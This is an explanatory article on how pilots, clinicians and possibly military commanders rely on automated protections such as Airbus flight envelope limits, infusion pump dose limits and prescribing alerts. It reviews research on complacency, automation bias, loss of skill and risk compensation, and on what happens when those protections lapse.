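# Reliance on automated protections, and what happens when they lapse: pilots, clinicians and military commanders

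## What automated protections are and how they can be missing

An automated protection is a machine function that blocks a dangerous action or warns the person attempting it. Airline pilots and hospital staff have worked with such functions for decades, so investigators have had many chances to see how people behave once they rely on a protection, and what happens when it is off, broken or was never there. The same questions arise for military commanders if an AI system checks whether their orders and strikes are lawful. The evidence is direct for pilots and clinicians, but for commanders it is mostly inferred from cockpits and hospitals, where the work is different.

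In January 2009 a US Airways Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese, lost thrust in both engines and came down on the Hudson River. In the last 50 feet the captain pulled the sidestick, the lever that controls pitch and roll, all the way back. At that low speed, the same pull could have stalled the wing of an older aircraft. The NTSB (2025), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded that the aircraft's protections allowed the captain to do this "without the risk of stalling the airplane".

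A nurse can make a comparably dangerous entry on the keypad of an infusion pump, the device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) reviewed error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. In one case, a pump was set to deliver norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 0.3 millilitres an hour instead of the prescribed 0.03. The researchers later loaded dose limits into test pumps and entered 32 tenfold errors like this one, all of which set off an alert.

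The Airbus has a hard limit, which the pilot cannot override in normal use, while the test pumps had soft limits, which warn but let the nurse continue.

### Flight envelope protection

A wing meets the oncoming air at an angle called the angle of attack. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical value, typically around 15 degrees according to *Stall* (2025), an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary. Beyond that value, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing's upper surface and lift drops suddenly, which is called a stall. Pulling the stick back increases the angle of attack, but recovery begins with reducing it. *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, treats this reduction as the most important step.

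The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft flies safely. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces, so engineers can program the limits of the envelope into the software. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn the pilot's input into movement. Airbus aircraft have a normal law, two versions of alternate law, and a direct law.

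SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* describes what each law does on the A330. In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall even with the stick fully back. They limit the nose to 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down, and the bank to 67 degrees. They also limit the load factor (lift as a multiple of weight), raise the nose when the aircraft flies too fast, and give a spoken warning when it is low and losing energy. Failures in the computers, sensors or engines remove these protections in steps.

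| Protection against | Normal law | Alternate law 1 | Alternate law 2 | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Hard limit | Nose-down tendency at low speed, plus a stall warning | As in alternate law 1, or warning only, depending on the failure | Warning only |
| Excessive speed | Full | Reduced | Reduced or none, depending on the failure | None |
| Excessive load factor | Full | Full | Full | None |
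| Steep bank | Full | Full | None | None |
| Steep climb or dive | Full | None | None | None |
| Low energy | Full | None | None | None |

Sources differ on how many failures it takes to remove the normal-law protections. Airbus (2023) states that they survive any single system failure and that only certain multiple failures remove them. SKYbrary's list for the A330, however, includes a single elevator fault among the triggers for alternate law 1. The aircraft enters alternate law 2 after, for example, faults in two air-data units or the loss of both engines. Direct law requires a more serious failure, such as that of all three primary flight computers.

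The Hudson aircraft stayed in normal law even though it had lost both engines. The FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) credits this to the captain's decision to start the auxiliary power unit, a small extra turbine that generates electricity. That decision was part of the reason the full-back pull was safe at the end of the flight.

A hard limit can surprise the person relying on it even when it works. Airbus's simulation of the ditching showed that the computers had weakened the captain's last nose-up inputs, although the wing's angle of attack was still about 3.5 degrees below the permitted maximum. The NTSB found that Airbus's training courses did not cover this effect.

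Boeing gave the 777 a soft limit instead of a hard one like Airbus's. As the pilot nears the edge of the flight envelope, the controls grow heavier and warnings appear, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the A321neo XLR, a long-range Airbus, require that no manoeuvre by the pilot can produce a stall while the protection works, so the aircraft needs no stall warning in normal operation. It must have one for any failure of the protection that Airbus cannot show to be extremely improbable. While the protection works, a pilot who hears no warning can therefore pull the stick fully back without stalling. After a failure, the same pull may stall the aircraft, because the lack of a warning means only that the wing is not yet close to stalling.

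Aircraft with these protections crash less often than aircraft without them. Airbus reports an 89 percent reduction in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners, though this is a manufacturer's figure and newer aircraft differ from older ones in other ways. According to the FAA, the stalls that still happen in protected aircraft typically follow a failure of the protections.

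### Dose limits and order checks

A "smart" infusion pump holds a drug library, a table in which the hospital enters each drug's usual concentrations and its lowest and highest acceptable doses. The entries can vary by ward, because a safe dose for an adult may kill a newborn. The nurse selects the drug and enters the dose or rate, and dose error reduction software (DERS) compares the entry with the table before the infusion starts. *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, describes two types of limit. If the entry is outside a soft limit, the nurse must confirm it to continue. If it is outside a hard limit, the nurse must enter a value within the range or program the pump as a "basic infusion" outside the library.

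How many errors a limit catches depends on where the hospital sets it. Kuitunen and colleagues set each upper limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose. For the opioid fentanyl, the highest usual dose was 2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per hour, so the limit was 2.2. A doubled dose would trigger an alert for a baby who needs 2, but a baby who needs only 0.5 could receive up to 4.4 times the intended dose without one. The researchers also entered one drug's rate on the pump running another. Only 24 percent of these mix-ups triggered an alert, because the wrong rate usually fell within the range for the drug that pump was running.

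Hard limits stop large errors. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined three years of pump records from a neonatal unit in Cincinnati. The pumps blocked all 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some of them at up to 29 times the permitted dose. Of the 20 attempts that the researchers examined by hand, five may have been nurses running the pump fast to fill the tubing rather than mistakes. But nurses overrode 79 percent of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum, often for doses only modestly above it.

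Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, counted 5,589 hard-limit blocks in a year in five adult intensive care units in Bogotá. One block stopped an attempt to give the sedative midazolam at 200 milligrams an hour, against a limit of 15. Yet 34 percent of all infusions in those units ran in basic mode, where the library's limits do not apply. In Cincinnati the figure was 13 percent, and one reason nurses used basic mode there was that the library lacked many of the fluids they needed to give.

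Electronic ordering systems apply similar checks earlier, when a doctor prescribes. The software checks the new order for harmful interactions with the patient's other drugs and for conflicts with recorded allergies. It also compares the dose with the usual range for someone of that age, weight or kidney function. Most systems show a warning that the doctor can dismiss, and hospitals can block some orders. The review *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* reports that computerized ordering and decision support prevent prescribing errors and make later steps, such as dispensing, safer. In Helsinki, Kuitunen and colleagues found that a missing check at the ordering stage had contributed to three of the 21 infusion-rate errors they studied. All these checks depend on the patient's records, so the software cannot detect a conflict with an allergy that nobody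 recorded.

A legality check would do a similar job for a commander. The commander would submit a proposed order or strike, and an AI function would assess whether it is lawful, then report the result, warn the commander, or refuse to pass the order on. Armed forces already have simpler aids, including the no-strike list, which identifies places protected from attack, such as hospitals and schools.

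### Lapses, and what a missing alert means

A lapse is any period when a protection the operator relies on is not working or does not apply. The danger depends a good deal on whether the operator knows about the lapse, as a few invented cases illustrate.

Suppose a fault wipes the drug library from a pump, and the screen shows a red "no dose limits" banner until a technician reloads the library. This is an announced lapse, meaning that the system signals the loss to the operator. The nurse knows the protection is gone and can ask a colleague to check the dose. The change from normal to alternate law on an Airbus is also an announced lapse, because the cockpit displays show it.

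Suppose a hospital's ordering system loses its connection to the allergy records, but its screens look the same. A doctor orders penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, and no warning appears. This is a silent lapse, in which the operator gets no sign that the protection is missing.

In a coverage gap, the protection works as designed but wasn't designed to catch the problem. For example, an automated legality check might compare a target's coordinates with a no-strike list and estimate the likely civilian casualties, but have no way to recognise that the fighters at the target are trying to surrender, which would make the attack unlawful. A commander who believes the check covers all of the law could submit the strike and get no objection. The mix-ups measured in Helsinki are an example of the same problem, at least for any nurse who assumes that the pump would catch them.

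A doctor or commander sees an alert only when the protection is running, it is designed to cover the danger, and the danger is present in the data. If any of these conditions fails, the screen shows no alert. A doctor therefore sees the same screen when a patient has no allergy as when a broken connection has prevented the allergy check, and can't tell from the screen whether the check was done.

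The absence of an alert can be weak evidence that an infusion is correct. Suppose nurses mix up two drugs' rates in 100 of 10,000 infusions, and the pumps raise no false alarms. At the Helsinki detection rate, the pumps alert on 24 of the mix-ups. That leaves 76 errors among the 9,976 infusions without an alert, a risk of about 0.76 percent, compared with 1 percent before any check. If the 100 errors were tenfold overdoses, and the pumps caught them all as they did in the test, the remaining risk would be zero. A pump that gives no alert looks the same to the nurse in both cases. The Helsinki researchers tested only four drugs, using cases they had devised themselves, so the percentages will differ elsewhere, but the gap between the two types of error comes from how range limits work.

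The A320's spoken low-speed warning never sounded on the Hudson flight, although the aircraft was slow enough to be in its stall-protection mode from 150 feet down. Terrain alerts take priority over this warning, and it does not sound below 100 feet in any case. Fifteen terrain alerts sounded between 300 feet and the water, and the NTSB judged that they had probably suppressed the low-speed warning. A marking on the speed display did show that the aircraft was this slow, but the investigators noted that an overloaded crew can miss it.

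People often still take the absence of a warning as approval. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* describes this habit among pilots who type figures into electronic flight bags, the tablets and laptops they use for performance calculations. They assume that data the machine accepts should be fine, even where no software has checked that the data are consistent. The habit is close to what researchers call complacency, which is checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, and automation bias, which is using an automated cue in place of one's own search for information.

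A "checked" message would remove part of the ambiguity. If it appeared only after the comparison with the allergy records was complete, its absence would have alerted the doctor at two in the morning. The commander would still have received the message, because the legality check had run as designed.

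## Complacency, automation bias and loss of skill

Complacency, automation bias and loss of skill can all lead people to miss the same danger, but in different ways. Complacency is checking a machine too little for failures it may have. Automation bias is letting an automated cue replace one's own search when making a decision, and so repeating the cue's errors and missing what it omits. Loss of skill is a decline in how well people do a task without the automation after they have worked with it for a while.

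Researchers count two kinds of error as signs of automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automation did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows an automated instruction or alert that is wrong.

In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, the ordering software loses its allergy data about once a month, so the staff should test it every day with a dummy order. One pharmacist is complacent because she tests it only once a week. She shows no automation bias, though, because she works through each patient's allergies herself before looking at the screen, so the software's failures don't affect her decisions. A second pharmacist runs the test every day, so he is not complacent. But one afternoon, after passing the test, the software raises a false alarm about a safe drug, and he shows automation bias by striking the drug off without checking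 the reference book. A third pharmacist has lost some skill. On a day when everyone knows the software is down, she checks the orders carefully but misses an interaction she would have caught five years earlier, before the software arrived.

Working closer to a limit because a protection is in place is a change in what people attempt, which makes it different from complacency, automation bias and loss of skill.

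The first pharmacist could go for years without making a mistake, so an experiment that counts mistakes would miss her. Most experiments on this subject count mistakes, which are easier to record than how often somebody looks at a screen.

### Missed failures in simulated flight

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The researchers measured how many of the malfunctions missed by the routine the participants caught. The share that the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

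After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were much worse at catching the failures it missed than people with the changeable one. This suggests that a machine doesn't have to be especially good for people to stop watching it, as long as it behaves consistently. When watching the systems was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Pilots and nurses nearly always have other tasks too.

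*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that included an unaided group to test whether people would have caught the same failures without automation. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, which simulated steering, while they watched a map and four gauges. Over eight runs of about eight minutes each, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required them to press a button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

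Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Blind faith in the aid doesn't easily explain these errors, because the students afterwards estimated its reliability at about 81 percent, when it was really 94. Students who made more errors tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate and relieved them of responsibility for the events.

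In the summary of their article, Skitka and colleagues wrote that the students without the aid outperformed the others, which is true of the events at which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68 for those without it.

On the 88 events where the aid worked, it added about 13 correct responses per hundred. On the 12 where it failed, there were about 52 fewer per hundred. As a rough estimate, gains and losses would have balanced if the aid had failed at about one event in five, assuming the students behaved the same way at any failure rate. But a missed event on a student's screen has no consequences, and the break-even rate would be very different if one miss in a thousand could bring down an aircraft.

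In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error, though the second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor showing the word "Verify" on the display made a difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many silent events.

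### Wrong alerts on a prescription

The closest clinical equivalent is an ordering system that fails to warn about a dangerous drug. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated ordering system. Each patient's list of drugs to prescribe included one that no doctor should have ordered. Ordering it was a potentially lethal mistake in one case and a serious one in five.

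Each student worked through three cases with no alerts, three with correct alerts and three with wrong ones. In the wrong-alert cases, the system gave no warning about the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

| Alerts in the study by Lyell and colleagues | Cases in which students missed the dangerous order | Cases in which students left out a safe drug |
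|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students who knew that no software was checking their orders missed about half of the dangerous ones. When students had alerts but the alerts failed, they missed more than three quarters. Part of the difference may come from the false alarm in the same case, since a student who had just dealt with one alert could easily have felt that the problem was solved. An experiment with missing alerts but no false alarms would show how much.

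Neither interruptions nor longer drug lists changed the results. Lyell and colleagues had expected them to, because many researchers believed that automation bias appears only when people do several tasks at once, as it did for Parasuraman's participants. The students were mostly doing one task and still deferred to the alerts. However, the longer lists may not have made the work much harder, because students without alerts did about as badly on short lists as on long ones.

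The students also made the opposite error. In 8.3 percent of cases, they saw a correct alert but overrode it and missed the danger, sometimes because they reasoned that the patient usually took the drug.

Because the students found so few dangerous orders on their own, the alerts could have failed often and still helped. If we count only missed dangers and repeat the arithmetic from Skitka's experiment, the alerts would have had to fail in nearly six cases out of ten before the students did better without them. Skitka's aid would have stopped helping at a much lower failure rate, because students working without it caught almost all the events it missed. A protection that helps a novice may therefore harm an expert who defers to it as much. Lyell and colleagues tested people with little prescribing experience in a study without real patients, so their percentages are weak evidence of how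 a senior doctor would perform on a ward.

*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study from clinical practice of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent of cases patients received heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners they did not need.

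### Experience as a defence

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, appraises a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether 27 radiologists would defer to AI. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

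Radiologists at all three levels of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent among the inexperienced, 24.8 percent among the moderately experienced and 45.5 percent among the very experienced.

The experiment compared results with good and bad advice, so part of the fall reflects the help that correct suggestions gave. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers, and systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Sánchez takes the experiment as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does so at work.

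An AI's omission can be harder to catch than a wrong suggestion, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to disagree. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. They seem to have assumed that unmarked areas were clear. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors.

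These effects may not be specific to automation. In another experiment in the review, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as the opinion of either an AI system or a human expert, and it impaired their diagnoses to a similar extent. If that holds elsewhere, replacing an automated legality check with a human legal adviser would not by itself stop commanders from following bad advice, though the adviser might give bad advice more or less often than the automated check.

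Despite these errors, AI can improve radiologists' results overall even if it makes them worse at the cases it misses, as with the aid in Skitka's simulator. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each image. Cancers discovered between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, though one would expect more of them if radiologists using AI had missed a large number of cancers.

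### Advice from language models

When software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can check it by looking there. A large language model, an AI system that produces text, may give a whole diagnosis with reasons, which takes longer to check.

One randomised trial in Sánchez's review tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult an AI model whenever they liked. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, despite their training. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

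In an earlier trial, Goh and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which physicians got little help from a model that outscored them. Half of the 50 physicians could use GPT-4, a model now several generations old, on difficult written cases. They scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that some physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test these explanations.

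Sánchez offers a hypothesis that would fit both trials. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so physicians cannot easily tell when to accept the model's answer, and will sometimes take bad advice and sometimes reject good advice. If this is right, it matters for legality checks, because checking whether an attack is proportionate seems more like checking a diagnosis than checking a mark on a scan. A commander could quickly compare coordinates with a no-strike list, but would have to go through the evidence again to confirm a judgement about expected civilian harm. No experiment in the review tested a commander or a legal question.

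Language models can also leave things out. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found that models asked to assess a lung nodule often failed to mention a life-threatening finding in the same case, even though they reported it when asked for everything significant.

### Loss of skill

All these experiments tested people while they had the automation, but loss of skill shows only when they work without it. Sánchez's search found only one study that directly measured this loss in physicians.

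Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without the software, 795 in the three months before it arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

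Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall also remained after a statistical adjustment for other factors. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. Once the centres had the software, patients examined without it may have differed from earlier patients in ways the adjustment missed. Detection could also have been falling already, or have varied with the season, and two three-month periods are too short to rule that out. Sánchez calls the result an early signal.

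Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost skill in the strict sense. They knew that the software was off, so for them the lapse was announced. A doctor who had grown used to its marks might still be able to recognise an adenoma but search less hard without them. Budzyń's figures cannot distinguish lost ability from reduced effort, or from a change in how the centres organised their work. The remedies would differ, because a doctor who has lost an ability needs practice, while one who has stopped looking hard may only need to be made aware of it.

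Patients are better off when the software is running. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 percent of patients when they used such software and 40.4 percent when they did not. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the software raised the rate from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. These gains are larger than the fall in Poland, though the patients were different. If the Polish result is right, the patients who are worse off are those whose doctor has come to rely on the software but is working without it.

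### Whether complacency is a real cause

Pilots have long blamed accidents on complacency, a term accident investigators also use. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reports that when the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed leading airline captains, more than half named complacency as the main cause of aviation accidents.

Moray and Inagaki objected to the term "complacency" in 2000, writing that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted by Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, in *Complacency*). They argued that a missed failure proves complacency only if the operator looked less often than some standard required. In Skitka's simulator, for example, a gauge that entered its red zone went back to normal after ten seconds, so a student who glanced at it every 20 seconds would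 have missed about half of these events. Whether that student looked too rarely depends on what else there was to watch and how serious a miss would be. An operator with several displays will miss some failures even on the best possible schedule.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* estimates that schedule for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In the model, the best schedule was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people with steady, highly reliable automation divided their attention in ways that carried a higher penalty than necessary, which seems to support the charge of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacent people would be expected to get worse.

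Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that complacency is a folk model, an idea that appeals to common sense but has little science behind it. One problem is that the explanation can be circular. An investigator learns that the crew missed a failure, concludes that they were complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason they missed it. No evidence could disprove such an explanation, because the only sign of complacency is the missed failure it is meant to explain.

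Parasuraman, who had run the 1993 experiment, replied with Sheridan and Wickens. They pointed to many experiments on three related concepts that the critics had also dismissed: situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers could define these concepts in measurable terms and use them to predict performance. This is a good answer to the charge that the whole field relies on common sense. It helps less with defending complacency as a concept, because complacency was not one of the three and still needs a standard of proper checking.

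Wang and Pinto describe a working definition meant to answer the objection. It requires that a person is monitoring automation, that they do so less often than would be best, and that performance visibly suffers as a result. Moray and Inagaki asked for the second condition. The third excludes a pharmacist who tests her software too seldom but has not yet made a mistake.

More checking would not prevent every error. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Carelessness may not be needed to explain the errors that more checking would prevent. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect and the difference between steady and varying reliability. The simulation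 has no attitude towards its work, so the pattern can arise without carelessness.

The experimental results hold whoever is right about the word. Compared with people working unaided, Skitka's students with the aid missed more events, and the breast-screening readers with AI missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed. This shows that the automation changed what they noticed. It doesn't show that they were wrong to look less, because an aid that catches 94 events in 100 gives its user a good reason to spend more time on something else.

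Following the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment is harder to excuse than missing a silent failure. Each instruction showed the students when to check, and a glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate would have exposed the error. A silent failure gives the operator no such cue. If a commander approved an unlawful strike that a legality check had passed, an inquiry could establish that the commander had relied on the check. To call the commander complacent, the inquiry would also need to know how often such checks fail and how many of the strikes they pass a careful commander would review again.

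## Treating a hard limit as a safety net

The pumps in the Bogotá study would not give midazolam faster than 15 milligrams an hour. A nurse who has selected the drug from the library can therefore be sure that the pump will not run at 200, but the limit still allows a dose that is too high for a frail patient, who may stop breathing at 10. If she trusts the pump to stop her before she does harm, she is assuming that harm begins where the hospital set the limit, and on most days nothing happens to contradict that assumption.

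Someone who treats a hard limit as a safety net may check less, such as by no longer recalculating a dose before pressing start. They may also work closer to the limit, like a pilot who flies slower approaches, believing the aircraft cannot stall. Or they may make the limit part of their normal technique, pushing a control as far as it will go and relying on the machine to stop in the right place. Laboratory experiments such as Skitka's measured only whether people checked less.

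### Using the limit as the method

When the ground-proximity "pull up" warning sounds in an Airbus in normal law, the correct procedure is to pull the sidestick all the way back, hold it there and apply full thrust. The computers find the steepest safe climb. In an aircraft without a hard limit, the pilot has to find it by hand, raising the nose until the stall warning starts and then easing off just enough. An Airbus pilot who pulled gently out of caution would climb less steeply and might hit a hillside.

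This works because the limit is very close to the most lift the wing can give, which is what the pilot wants. Engine limits do not always match the pilot's needs so well. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a paper for the American pilots' union ALPA, describes engine computers that let a pilot slam the throttle forward in an emergency and get the most thrust the software allows, which may be less than the engine can produce. One airline had capped its A319 engines at 22,000 pounds of thrust each, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500 and the engines could produce 30,000. Airlines set such caps to save fuel and reduce engine wear, but the caps also limit the thrust available to a pilot trying to escape a sudden change in the wind.

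On the MD-90, by contrast, the pilot could push the levers through a bar at the end of their normal travel and get more than 30,000 pounds of thrust. Rogers wanted every protection to have a simple override for emergencies, as one might expect from a pilots' union. But he acknowledged that protections had tended to improve accident rates and that very high thrust can make an A319 harder to control.

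The method also requires the protection to be on. Air France 447 had lost that protection and was in alternate law when it stalled in 2009.

A commander could use a legality check in a similar way, by revising a strike plan until it passed. This is an analogy, not evidence about commanders, and the method would probably be less sound for them. A pilot escaping a hillside wants as much lift as possible, whereas a commander should not be aiming for as much civilian harm as the law allows. Each revision also creates another chance that the check will miss a real problem. A plan that passes on the sixth attempt may be lawful, or it may be a version that the check assesses poorly.

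### Behavioural adaptation and the Munich taxis

Road-safety researchers have studied the tendency to work closer to the limit more than researchers in aviation or medicine have. They call it behavioural adaptation, or risk compensation, and define it as a change in behaviour that cancels some or all of a safety measure's benefit. According to risk homeostasis theory, the most radical version of this idea, people adjust their behaviour to stay near the level of risk they are willing to accept. If cars become safer but drivers accept as much risk as before, the theory predicts that drivers will take more chances until the accident rate returns to its earlier level.

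Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, which usually lets the driver keep steering. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, chose to test them because they had done well in trials but few cars yet had them. The researchers worked with a Munich taxi company and randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS. Random assignment mattered because private buyers of safer cars may be more careful to begin with.

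The taxis with ABS did not have significantly fewer accidents than the others, and their drivers took more risks. Risk homeostasis theory predicts both results, but the study could have missed a modest benefit that was too small to reach statistical significance. Taxi drivers also brake hundreds of times a day, so they quickly learn what the brakes can do. A private driver might go years without feeling ABS work and would have less reason to adapt to it.

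A later study of taxi drivers in Oslo, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), found that taxis with ABS followed the car in front more closely. Airbags had no clear effect of this kind. One plausible reason is that drivers can feel better brakes on an ordinary trip but notice an airbag only in a crash.

Other evidence suggests that drivers do not fully compensate for ABS. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lent six instrumented cars to drivers for two months each, one month with ABS and one without. The type of brake had no significant effect on speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or overtaking. A month may be too short for new habits to form, but it is long enough to rule out a large, immediate change.

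Higher accident figures are also not enough to show that a protection has made drivers overconfident, because some drivers may be unable to use it properly. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and among women driving cars with ABS. One explanation the researchers considered was physical strength, since younger men may be better able to brake hard enough to benefit from the system.

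If pilots had taken enough extra risk to cancel out the benefit of the hard limit, loss-of-control accidents would have stayed at their old rate, but Airbus reports a much lower one. Pilots could still have adapted in part, flying closer to the stall than they used to while being much safer overall.

Even partial adaptation matters when a protection lapses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a protection prevents four out of five accidents and that people respond by taking twice as many risks. While the protection works, accidents fall to 40 percent of the old rate. If it stops working and nobody changes their behaviour, accidents rise to twice the old rate. People would be worse off overall only if the protection were missing for more than 37.5 percent of the work, but a patient treated during any lapse would face twice the old risk.

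### What clinicians and pilots say about relying on protections

Interviews provide the most direct evidence that clinicians expect a system to catch their mistakes, but there is little of it. Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020), in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a large English hospital whose electronic prescribing system checked dose ranges, allergies and drug interactions. Participants said they expected these checks to prevent errors, and felt that this made them complacent.

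The same prescribers also reported dismissing alerts without thinking, because there were so many. One junior doctor described getting used to the warnings and clicking them away, at the risk of prescribing a drug the patient should not have. Prescribers may rely on the system while dismissing its alerts because they expect a really dangerous order to produce something more noticeable. But in many systems, such an order would produce the same kind of alert, which a doctor in a hurry could also click away.

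Alshahrani and colleagues do not report how many of the 23 expected the system to intervene, and none of the quotations they print states that belief directly. One nurse disapproved of relying on the computer, saying that a kidney doctor ought to know the right dose of the blood thinner enoxaparin without it. The study took place in a single hospital, and people's explanations of their own errors can be wrong.

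Much larger surveys asked about dependence on computerised ordering in general. For *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* (2007), Ash, Sittig and colleagues telephoned representatives of 176 American hospitals with such systems, and 83 percent rated dependence on the technology as moderately to very important. But the interviewers had asked whether it would be a significant issue if the computer went down. A hospital could answer yes because its staff had no paper forms, even if every doctor checked every order. In another survey, *Organization-wide adoption of computerized provider order entry systems*, about 82 percent of physicians and 83 percent of nurses agreed that such a system had increased "computer dependency", which could also mean either needing the computer to place orders or relying on it to check them.

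Campbell, Sittig and colleagues separated these meanings in a 2007 paper on overdependence on computerised ordering. They described the chaos when a system goes down without a good backup, and clinicians who could no longer work efficiently without it. They also found that users had false expectations about how accurate the system's data were. Of the three, this is closest to believing that the system would catch an error, though trusting the data on a screen is different from expecting a warning.

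*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* (PSQH, 2016), a bulletin from an American medication-safety organisation, describes a case of such trust. A pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the ordering system in place of Dilantin, a seizure drug. A nurse later noticed that the display on the dispensing cabinet did not match the handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but wrongly trusted the cabinet. The bulletin also cites other research in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice from technology in 6 to 11 percent of cases.

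For infusion pumps, the evidence about what nurses believe is weaker still. NursingCenter (2018) describes a case in which a nurse may have thought the drug library was active when it was not, and the pump gave no dose warning. The Joint Commission gives a similar example, in which a health worker on a busy floor entered the wrong flow rate without using the library and seriously injured a patient. That worker may have forgotten that the limits were off, or may have known and mistyped the number.

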